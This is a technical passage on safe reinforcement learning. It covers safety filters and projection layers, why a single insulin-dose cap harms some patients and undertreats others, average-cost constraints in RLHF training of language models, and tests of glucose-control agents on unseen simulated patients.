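The matrix maps (1, −1) to itself, so a change that speeds up one wheel and slows the other by the same amount passes through unchanged. It maps (1, 1) to (0, 0), so speeding up or slowing down both wheels equally has no effect. The agent can therefore learn to turn differently but not to slow down. An agent that proposes (3, 2) may keep driving at the limit even when the floor is slippery and the best speeds are (1.2, 0.8).

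When the action is a single quantity, the gradient vanishes completely if the agent proposes more than the cap. Suppose the cap is two units of insulin, the best dose is one, and the agent proposes three. Proposing 2.9 or 3.1 would also deliver two units, so the gradient is zero and the patient keeps receiving twice the best dose. Random variation in the proposals can help, but only if some of them fall under the cap.

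Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, identified this as a general problem with projection layers. They expect it to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposed actions are often far outside the permitted set. Their remedy avoids sending a gradient through the projection by using the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for finding the best point within a set of limits.

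Suppose the cart's wheels can also run backwards at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the agent proposes (3, 2). The program first projects the proposal to (2.5, 1.5) and uses the critic to find which direction would improve the result from there. If that direction is to slow both wheels equally, the program finds the permitted action furthest in that direction, which is (−1.5, −1.5). It then moves a small fraction of the way from (2.5, 1.5) to that action. Moving a tenth of the way gives the *reference action*, (2.1, 1.2). Finally, the program adjusts the policy to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the reference action. This pushes the policy towards lower speeds even though its original proposal was over the limit.

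Lin and colleagues tested the Frank-Wolfe method on bike sharing, a communication network and two simulated robots, with five training runs per task. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, with a limit on the total power of its six joints, the method scored an average of 6,513 points, compared with 2,747 for a standard agent with projection added and 1,399 for one with a projection layer inside the policy. Every method finished with a projection, so all the actions the robots carried out were within the limit. Before projection, the Frank-Wolfe agent's proposed actions broke the limit in 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for three widely used algorithms and about 15% for a method designed for cost budgets.

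Shrinking does not fully solve the problem either. It distinguishes (3, 2) from (4, 3), but sends (3, 2) and (6, 4) to the same point because they lie on the same line from zero. Kasaura and colleagues proposed *radial squashing*, which applies tanh to the distance along that line. It turns (3, 2) into about (2.04, 1.36) and (6, 4) into about (2.37, 1.58), so the agent can still learn to slow down. But it also alters permitted proposals. For example, (1.2, 0.8) becomes (1.11, 0.74). The cart can also approach the speed limit but never reach it.

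### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady. All three methods used the same set of safe states, which the researchers calculated from the equations of motion and a bound on outside disturbances. They tested each method with five learning algorithms and ran every combination ten times.

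None of the filtered agents broke the safety condition, while the unfiltered agents were still breaking it after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Although a random action ignores what the agent was trying to do, it lets the agent experience the whole permitted range, whereas projection repeatedly returns it to the edge. This could also leave very few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so projection also needed a backup.

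The comparison also tested whether to train the agent on the action it proposed or on the one the equipment carried out after an intervention. Training on the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because a random substitute can be very different from anything the policy would choose. Training on the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened worked best. The filter still enforces the hard limit, while the penalty teaches the agent to propose fewer actions that need correcting.

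These results come from two small tasks where safety and performance mostly go together, since a pendulum at its balance point is both safe and successful. They are weaker evidence about tasks where the best action is close to a dangerous one.

Kasaura and colleagues benchmarked 13 algorithms under more demanding limits. They used four simulated robots and 12 limits on quantities such as total joint power, with ten training runs for each combination. A simple method that applies the projection outside the agent did surprisingly well. It trains the critic on the proposed actions, so the critic learns what each one leads to after projection.

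Many earlier studies used a slightly different baseline that trained the critic only on executed actions. The policy then relied on the critic's estimates for forbidden proposals, for which the critic had no data. This resembles the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues found in agents trained on fixed datasets. Training the critic on proposals instead raised the average score from 856 to 3,959 on a walking robot with two limits, and from 987 to 3,179 on a hopping robot.

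Part of the Frank-Wolfe method's earlier advantage probably came from comparison with weak baselines. On HalfCheetah, with the same power limit that Lin and colleagues had used, it scored 6,213. The simple method with a penalty scored 8,475 using the same underlying algorithm, and shrinking scored 9,165. Frank-Wolfe was the best of its family on a simpler task, a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, but elsewhere it was not clearly better and took much longer to run.

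Projection layers inside the policy were slower still. Kasaura and colleagues could run them on the three larger robots only by cutting each training step to 16 examples, and the layers did not clearly beat the faster methods. Radial squashing usually worked well, but with one algorithm it failed, for unknown reasons, on a limit that most other methods handled easily.

### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

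These comparisons did not explain why the position of the projection should matter when the equipment carries out the same action either way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a journal paper, addresses this question with proofs and experiments.

In the first arrangement, the filter is part of the environment. The agent proposes (3, 2), the cart moves at (2.5, 1.5), and the agent observes only the result. The learning algorithm needs no changes. In the second, the filter is part of the policy. The agent's action is then (2.5, 1.5), the critic receives only permitted actions as input, and the gradient passes through the projection during training.

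Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best possible policy achieves the same reward with either placement of the filter, assuming that the permitted set is convex and a safe action is always available. Neither placement therefore rules out a good solution, although the choice may affect whether training finds one.

For some algorithms, it has no effect on training either. These algorithms use a *stochastic* policy, which draws its action at random from a distribution, and a critic that scores states but not actions. If both versions start with the same parameters and experience, every update is identical.

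The arrangements differ for a *deterministic* policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state. Training such a policy requires a critic that scores actions. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would give (3, 2) and (4, 3) the same value, because they have the same result. Its estimates would be flat in the direction of the limit, so training would not move the policy back towards it. A real critic's errors, however, may create a slope that helps to move the policy back.

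When the filter is part of the policy, the projection removes the same part of the gradient regardless of the critic, as the matrix for the cart showed. Corners remove even more. If the cart's first wheel also had a limit of 2.5, the filter would move the proposal (4, 2) and every proposal close to it to the corner at (2.5, 1.5), so the gradient would be zero in all directions.

### Remedies for lost information

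When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight $w$ times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.5 for (3, 2) and 4.5 for (4, 3), so the two actions now receive different rewards. Because the critic's estimates include future penalties, the agent also learns to avoid states where the filter is likely to intervene.

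A penalty in the reward cannot fix training when the gradient has to pass through the projection. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance between the proposed action and the permitted set directly to the policy's loss. This *distance loss* pulls proposals back towards the permitted set, but it is zero at the edge, so it cannot move them any further inside. It also does not account for later interventions.

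Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the total present and future penalties for each proposed action. Its gradient bypasses the projection and, like the reward penalty, can move the policy past the edge of the allowed set into its interior.

They tested these remedies on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task with three obstacles, and a house with a battery and a heat pump, training each version seven times. The table gives the average return (the total reward in an episode) for TD3, a deterministic algorithm. Returns closer to zero are better. Each remedy's result is from the best of four penalty weights.

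| Task | Filter in environment | Environment, with penalty | Filter in policy | Policy, with distance loss | Policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| House | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy worked slightly better than putting it in the environment on the pendulum task, but much worse on the other three tasks, where some training runs never converged. In statistical tests, at least one of the two versions with a remedy always matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment.

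The comparison favors every remedy, because each was scored at the best of four weights while the plain versions had only one try. Results also varied widely between test episodes. The best navigation score, −26.1, has a standard deviation of 18.2. The broad pattern is more convincing than any small difference in the table because it matches the theory.

Which remedy worked better depended on how close the best action was to the limit. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, the drone and the house, where actions that perform well are mostly also safe. The distance loss was enough in the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to an obstacle, so the best safe action is usually at the edge of the permitted set. Insulin dosing with a well-chosen cap is probably like the first three tasks, since the right dose is usually well below the cap.

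The same penalty weight can help on one task and hurt on another. On the drone task, with the filter in the environment, the heaviest penalty reduced interventions from 194 per episode to 46 and improved performance. On the pendulum, the same weight eliminated interventions, but the return fell from −11.5 to −45.5. A heavier penalty can also increase interventions. With A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy, the heaviest penalty raised them from 57 to 100 per episode in the navigation task.

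The A2C experiments also confirmed the proof of identical training, since without remedies both arrangements gave exactly the same results on every task. In the house task, however, the published A2C figures for the distance loss are identical to those for TD3 at all four weights, which looks like a copying error.

Putting the filter in the policy also made training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower, depending on how complicated the projection was. Markgraf and colleagues recommend putting the filter in the environment as a strong starting point, especially when a good penalty weight is hard to find. Putting it in the policy is worth considering when better performance justifies the extra computation.

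In either arrangement, the filter has to stay on after training. When the plain drone agent with its filter in the environment was tested, the filter still intervened 194 times per episode, correcting most of the agent's proposed actions.

### Exact enforcement of a wrong threshold

All the hard methods apply the threshold they are given, even if it is wrong. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly states that its guarantees hold only if the model covers how the real system can behave and measurement errors stay within known bounds. The perfect safety records in its experiments depended on simulated systems that met both conditions. A filter that predicts one person's response to each dose also depends on a model that covers how that person can respond.

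Projection and clipping are especially sensitive to errors in the threshold because they put every corrected action exactly on it. If the threshold is slightly too high, every corrected action is slightly unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests studying projections that stop some distance inside the permitted set. Replacing the proposed action with a cautious backup also keeps the agent away from the threshold, but only when the proposed action exceeds it.

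A penalty based on the wrong threshold has a further effect, since it trains the agent to regard everything below that number as acceptable.

Suppose a hospital applies the woman's cap of 2.2 units to the more sensitive man, who can safely take only 1.1 units at a glucose reading of 180. If the agent proposes 3 units, clipping reduces the dose to 2.2, twice his safe limit. If it proposes 1.5, all of these methods allow the dose because it is within the cap, and his glucose falls to 30.

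## Calculating whom a single limit fails

A cap that suits the woman can harm the more sensitive man. A designer can calculate how many people a shared cap would endanger and how many it would leave undertreated. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that each unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by the same amount from any starting level, that nobody has eaten recently, and that no earlier insulin is still working.

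Clinics use the same linear formula. In *Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents*, Hegab (2022) followed 93 young people with type 1 diabetes. Their correction dose was the glucose reading minus a target of 120 mg/dL, divided by the patient's sensitivity. Doses were at least two to three hours apart to avoid stacking. The patients needed more insulin to correct the same reading in the morning than later in the day. The calculation below leaves out this variation because it gives each person a constant sensitivity.

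### Two people and one cap

Two people, A and B, both have a glucose of 220 mg/dL. The floor is 70 and the target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers A's glucose by 50 and B's by 15.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (mg/dL per unit) | 50 | 15 |
| Dose that reaches 110 | 110/50 = 2.2 units | 110/15 = 7.3 units |
| Largest safe dose | 150/50 = 3 units | 150/15 = 10 units |
| Glucose after 4 units | 20 | 160 |
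| Glucose after 3 units | 70 | 175 |

A cap of 4 units lets A fall to 20, which can be fatal, and still leaves B 50 above the target. A cap of 3 protects A with no margin and leaves B at 175. B needs a cap of at least 7.3, and A would be in danger long before receiving that much.

A cap of 3 is clearly the better of the two because the error it causes is less serious. B's 175 is within the range that diabetes researchers usually accept, and B can have another dose later. But B will need several doses, hours apart, for a correction that A gets in one.

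Differences of this size are realistic. *A Review of Insulin-Dosing Formulas for Continuous Subcutaneous Insulin Infusion* (King, Kuroda and colleagues, 2016) reports that sensitivity is usually between 20 and 100 mg/dL per unit, a fivefold range. A common rule estimates sensitivity as 1,700 divided by a person's daily units of insulin. By that rule, A takes about 34 units a day and B, whose sensitivity is just below the usual range, takes about 113.

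Sensitivity is a *hidden parameter*, meaning the agent cannot observe it, so a deterministic policy proposes the same dose for A and B if nothing else in the state distinguishes them.

### From two people to a population

To extend the calculation, the designer needs a distribution of sensitivities. Suppose sensitivity is *log-normal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Let the median sensitivity be 30 and the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\sigma$, be 0.5. About 95% of people then have a sensitivity between 11 and 80.

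A log-normal variable is never negative, which is why *Systematically In Silico Comparison of Unihormonal and Bihormonal Artificial Pancreas Systems* used this distribution to create its simulated patients. The assumed spread is also plausible. Without the most and least sensitive 5% of people, the highest sensitivity is 5.2 times the lowest, close to the fivefold range that King and colleagues give. In very small newborns, *Pilot study of a model-based approach to blood glucose control* found that this ratio was 6.6 in short trials and more than 10 in longer ones.

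A dose of $u$ units takes a person below 70 if $uS$ is more than 150, where $S$ is their sensitivity. It leaves them short of the target if $uS$ is less than 110. The shares of the population are therefore

$$P_{\text{low}}(u) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(150/u) - \ln 30}{0.5}\right), \qquad P_{\text{short}}(u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(110/u) - \ln 30}{0.5}\right).$$

The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a cap of 3 units, people whose sensitivity is above $150/3 = 50$ fall below the floor. For this cutoff, $z = (\ln 50 - \ln 30)/0.5 = 1.02$, and $\Phi(1.02)$ is about 0.85, so about 15% of people are in danger. The table gives the results if everyone receives the full cap.

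| Cap (units) | Below 70 | From 70 to 110 | Short of the target (above 110) | Still above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 24% | 43% | 1% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% | 66% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 21% |

The people in the last column are also counted in the column before it. The figures describe what the cap allows, so an agent that usually gives less than the cap will harm fewer people than the table shows. A cap of 4 permits a harmful dose for 33% of people and prevents the full correction for 43%. For the remaining 24%, it allows the full correction and prevents a harmful dose.

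These percentages depend heavily on the assumed median. If the median were 45, near the middle of the usual range, a cap of 3 would take 42% of people below the floor.

### Why no single cap removes both errors

A cap of $u$ works for people whose sensitivity is between $110/u$ and $150/u$. Raising the cap lowers both ends of this range, which helps less sensitive people and endangers more sensitive ones. The upper end is always $150/110 = 1.36$ times the lower end. A is 3.3 times as sensitive as B, so no cap can work for both.

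The range includes the most people when the median is at its centre on a logarithmic scale, which happens at a cap of about 4.3 units. The cap then works for 24% of the population. In general, if the harmful dose is $R$ times the effective dose for each person, the largest share that one cap can suit is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

Lowering the cap reduces the first error but never eliminates it, because a log-normal distribution has no maximum. Protecting all but one person in a thousand requires a cap of about 1.07 units, which brings a person of median sensitivity down only to 188.

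The 24% figure also reflects a strict definition of success, which counts someone who ends at 115 as a failure. If any result from 70 to 180 is acceptable, $R$ rises to $150/40 = 3.75$, and the best cap, about 2.6 units, works for 81% of people. The rest are split evenly between those who fall below 70 and those who stay above 180.

Setting the cap there treats both failures as equally bad. With the example reward at the start, which gives minus ten for a low reading, the shared dose with the highest average reward is lower, at about 1.6 units. At that dose, 1.3% of people fall below 70 and 34% stay above 180. Choosing a shared cap therefore means deciding how many people may go undertreated to spare one person a dangerous low.

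Pump makers avoid choosing one dose limit for everyone. For example, the pump described in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* lets the user set the largest single dose anywhere from 0.05 to 30 units.

### When one number is enough

The formula gives two conditions under which a fixed limit is adequate, one of which is that people or machines vary little. With $R$ still at 1.36, a single cap works for about 95% of the population if $\sigma$ is 0.08, which puts nearly everyone's sensitivity between 26 and 35. Motors of the same model may vary less. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and the torque that damages a motor is 1.36 times the torque the job needs, one cap works for 99.8% of them.

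The other condition is a wide gap between effective and harmful doses. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, one cap can suit 95% of people if the harmful dose is about seven times the effective one. Some drugs have such a gap, but insulin does not.

For insulin, the ratio of the largest safe dose to the dose that reaches the target also falls as glucose rises. At a reading of 150, the ratio is 2 and the best shared cap for that reading works for 51% of people. At 400, the ratio is 1.14 and the best shared cap works for 10%. A cap that varies with glucose therefore still fails many people if everyone with the same reading has the same cap.

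Both conditions concern the people who will use the system, so Kwon and colleagues tested their agents on simulated patients outside the training group.

### What an average over people hides

In this model, each person's sensitivity is constant, so the risk from a cap of 3 falls entirely on the same 15% of people, who go low every time they receive the full cap.

Suppose 100 people use the system for a day. Ninety of them have a cost of 0, and the other ten each have a cost of 10, perhaps for ten low readings. The average is 1, so the policy meets a budget of 1. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, costs had a similar pattern across episodes, but a bad episode could happen to anyone. Here the same ten people have the cost every day, so after 30 days each of them has a total of 300 and everyone else still has zero. The policy still satisfies the constraint of a CMDP whose expectation covers all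 100 people.

Designers can apply the same budget more strictly.

| Constraint | What it requires | Do these 100 people meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost over everyone is at most 1 | Yes |
| Per group | Mean cost within each group is at most 1 | Depends on the groups |
| Probability | At most a stated share of people exceed 1 | Yes if the share is 10%, no if it is 5% |
| Per person | Each person's mean cost over time is at most 1 | No |
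| Worst case | Nobody's cost exceeds 1 on any day | No |

Averaging by group reveals the problem only if the groups reflect the hidden parameter. If all ten people are in one group of 20, that group's average is 5 and the problem is obvious. If they are spread evenly over five groups of 20, every group averages exactly 1 and passes. Hegab found that sensitivity was correlated with age, body mass index, stage of puberty and total daily insulin, so grouping patients by any of these would probably work better than grouping them by clinic. Each group still needs enough people for a reliable average, and an unusually sensitive person in a resistant group remains unprotected.

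A probability constraint that lets 10% of people exceed the budget doesn't limit how far they exceed it. Ten people in a hundred could each have a cost of 1,000, and the policy would still pass.

A probability constraint is also harder to train on. *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) studies a constraint on the chance that a whole episode is safe. Estimates of its gradient are noisy because they depend on everything that happens in the episode. Limiting the average number of violations is easier and can enforce the same guarantee. If a policy averages at most 0.05 low readings a day, at most 5% of days can include one, since each such day adds at least one reading to the total. But if bad days average ten low readings, the same limit allows only 0.5% of days to be bad, ten times stricter than intended.

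Chen and Paternain compromise by counting the stretches of consecutive steps in which every step is safe. A stretch of one step gives the average constraint, and a stretch as long as the episode gives the probability constraint. They report a better balance of reward and safety than either extreme on simulated driving and rolling tasks, but the designer has to choose a suitable length.

A per-person constraint identifies all ten people, but it requires a separate cost estimate for each, and new users have no record to estimate from. If everyone must also share one cap, the most sensitive person determines it. Individual caps avoid this, but they depend on accurate estimates of each person's sensitivity. A person's average cost can also hide bad days.

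The designer first has to choose a worst case. If it is a sensitivity of 100, the top of the usual range, the cap for a reading of 220 is 1.5 units. At that dose, a person of median sensitivity ends at 175, and B ends at 197.5. Everyone else gets less insulin because the cap is set for the most sensitive person the designer considered.

Strict limits do have an advantage during training. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under an average budget, and only one guarantees safety during training. Seven of the eight they list for a fixed limit that must hold at every step guarantee it. As with safety filters, these guarantees depend on assumptions about the system, which may be uncertain. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without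 Strong Duality*, Ma et al. (2025) found that a method that ignored this uncertainty could violate worst-case constraints even in a simple grid world.

### Average harm in a language model

Averages can hide harm in language models too. Developers often train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, supplies the reward. The state is the user's prompt, and the whole answer can count as one action.

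In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and labels for safe and unsafe answers. Harmful answers have a positive cost and harmless answers have a negative one.

The researchers originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and enforced that limit with a Lagrange multiplier. After three rounds of training, the share of test answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

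This average is weaker than the one for insulin because a very safe answer has a negative cost, which can fully offset a harmful one. A good day with insulin has a cost of zero, so it lowers the average without offsetting the cost of a bad day. Wachi and colleagues rule out such offsetting in their survey by assuming that costs are never negative.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this offsetting *safety compensation*. In its example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are harmful.

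The RePO method replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. The two costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. Numbers that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero, so the new limit requires every answer to be safe.

During training, RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and applies a penalty to the unsafe ones. The weight of this penalty can only rise, up to a maximum, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier falls once the average is within the limit, even if many answers are still unsafe. Peng and colleagues showed the difference with a model that already met the average limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

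They also compared the methods on two small language models.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Average limit (Safe RLHF) | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Average limit (Safe RLHF) | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

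With a limit on average cost, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that to about 9% without making the model less helpful than it was before safety training. RePO also lowered the average cost, so some of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty overall.

The cost model's percentages may also overstate how many answers are safe, because the same model guided the training. GPT-4, an independent judge given mostly different prompts, rated far fewer answers as safe but also preferred RePO. By both measures, some of RePO's answers were still unsafe, as expected of a method that relies on a penalty.

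Other researchers have kept the average limit for practical reasons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the worst violation among all possible answers, which it calls "brittle". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a deliberately stricter average limit, then tests whether it meets the actual limit with high confidence. This guards against an unlucky sample, but very safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the average.

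*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course. Its method compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training, and it can give extra weight to the most harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the version that counted only this harmful tail produced 97% safe answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. That version also had a higher average cost, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen Safe RLHF, which gave more unsafe answers.

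The improvement came with some loss of helpfulness, and not every weighting worked. A version that focused on a single percentile produced only 88% safe answers, with large differences between training runs. The tail-focused version's advantage was also less clear on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. An independent language model rated the tail-focused version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 28.6% of prompts and more harmful for 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

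## Testing the limit on people and systems not seen in training

The percentages for a shared cap came from an assumed spread of insulin sensitivity. Measuring how often a real system fails requires testing it on people who were not part of its training. Kwon and colleagues ran such a test on simulated patients and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### One patient for training, nine for testing

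The study used 30 virtual bodies (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) weighing from 24 to 111 kg. Kwon and colleagues adapted each body to three settings: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond weakly to it. Every five minutes, the agent could recommend a *bolus* (a single dose of insulin) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat. Patients with a pump also received background insulin at a fixed rate that the agent did not control.

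For each age group in each setting, Kwon and colleagues trained the agent on patient 1 and then had it treat patients 2 to 10 without further training. They used a single training patient because data on individual patients are often scarce. They tested eight algorithms this way, which made 72 combinations, and averaged the results over three training runs.

All eight algorithms are designed to keep the expected cost within a budget during training. CPO stands for constrained policy optimisation, and PPO-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows results without a safety filter. *Time in range* is the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

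| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

CPO kept glucose in range for about two and a half fewer hours a day on new patients than on the training patient. Seven algorithms kept the training patient in range more than 80% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues consider satisfactory, but all seven fell below that level on new patients. PCPO had never learned to control glucose, so it did not get worse.

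Even without a filter, the simulator enforced several action limits. For every patient, it rejected any bolus when the sensor read under 70 and allowed at most eight a day. It also set a minimum time between boluses and a maximum bolus size, both specific to the patient. Every delivered dose obeyed these limits, but new patients still often had low glucose.

### A filter with the same rules for everyone

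Kwon and colleagues then added two safety filters to the trained policies, one at a time. The simpler filter follows fixed rules modelled on commercial pumps that stop delivering insulin when glucose is low.

| Current reading | What the fixed-rule filter does |
|---|---|
| Under 70 | Blocks insulin and makes the patient eat, for example, 15 g of carbohydrate |
| Under 100 and falling | Blocks insulin |
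| Over 250, with less than 2 units of active insulin | Forces a bolus |

The appendix also lists the level for stopping insulin as 90, but its description and its pseudocode both use 100.

These thresholds are the same for a child of 24 kg and an adult of 111 kg. Suppose the woman whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit has a reading of 260 with 1.9 units still active. Those units will take her to 165, so another unit would help. With the same reading and active insulin, the more sensitive man, whose glucose falls by 100 per unit, will reach 70. The rule requires a dose for him too, and even half a unit would take him to 20.

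A forced dose can also start a cycle. If it lowers glucose below 70, the filter makes the patient eat. Glucose then rises, perhaps past 250, and the filter forces another dose. Kwon and colleagues observed large swings of this kind. With PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean) rose from 32% without a filter to 40% with the fixed rules.

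### A filter that forecasts each patient's glucose

The predictive filter estimates what each dose would do to the patient. Its forecasting model learns a set of typical glucose curves, $B_1$ to $B_K$, and predicts a new patient's glucose changes as a weighted sum of them. It finds the weights from the patient's recent data by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k B_{k,i}\Big)^2 + \rho \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^2.$$

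Here $y_i$ is an observed change in glucose, $B_{k,i}$ is the change that curve $k$ predicts at that point, and $w_k$ is the weight on that curve. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, discourages extreme weights. This calculation is quick and needs no retraining, but it needs some history. Until enough history is available, the filter uses fixed rules.

At each decision, the filter works as follows:

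1. If glucose is under 60, it favours rescue carbohydrate and penalises insulin.
2. If glucose is from 60 to just under 80, it makes no forecast, because small errors there had caused it to recommend food over and over.
3. If glucose is 80 or more, it takes the boluses that the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts the result of each pair.
4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 at any point or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat under 180.

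It also penalises every bolus above the smallest one when glucose is between 70 and 180. A patient at 72 can therefore receive a small dose without a forecast check.

The threshold of 80 is a fixed outcome threshold of 70 plus a margin of 10, and it applies to every patient. The permitted dose differs between patients because their forecasts differ. With perfect forecasts, no active insulin and a reading of 180, the threshold of 80 would allow the woman 2 units and the man 1.

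The penalties are finite, so the filter is not a hard limit. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a penalised action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% chance and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 5 still leaves the dangerous dose with a 5.7% chance. A penalty of 15 reduces it to about 3 in a million. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty size for each algorithm from its results on separate validation data.

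### Fewer lows or fewer highs

The table compares the filters for two algorithms on new patients with type 1 diabetes. The event rates and the time in range do not add up to 100%, so the event rates are better for comparing filters than for working out hours per day.

| Algorithm and filter | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no filter | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
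| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no filter | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules fail because they reduce one danger but increase another. Across the 24 pairings of algorithm and diabetes setting, the fixed rules produced fewer blood sugar lows than the predictive filter in 21 and more highs in 23. The predictive filter kept blood sugar in range for more of the time in nearly every comparison.

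Which filter is better therefore depends on how much worse a low is than a high. With CPO, the predictive filter gives 6.9 points fewer highs but 3.7 points more lows than the fixed rules, so the fixed rules are better if a low is more than about twice as bad as a high. With PPO-Lag, the fixed rules are better only if a low is more than about 20 times as bad.

The *risk index* in the last column is zero at a reading of about 112 and close to 7.7 at both 70 and 180, so the two ends of the range count as equally risky. It rises faster on the low side, to about 18 at a reading of 54. Unlike the event rates, it reflects how far a reading is out of range, and on this measure the predictive filter was better for both algorithms. A hospital that mainly fears severe lows would want the number of readings under 54 for each filter.

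### Gains by type of diabetes

The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the predictive filter added.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
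| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The headline gains of 13 to 14 points come only from type 2 diabetes treated with a pump. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the average across all eight algorithms is 4.5. Without the two algorithms that got worse, it is about 6.1.

The predictive filter could do little for PCPO because it only adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy already proposes. Without a pump, PCPO's time in range was 47% with the fixed rules and 45% with the filter, because the rules can force an action that the policy would rarely choose.

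Without a pump, glucose also became more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues think rescue meals are the likely cause, because they raise glucose suddenly. The added variability may be worth accepting to avoid a severe low, but a smoother policy would have needed fewer rescues.

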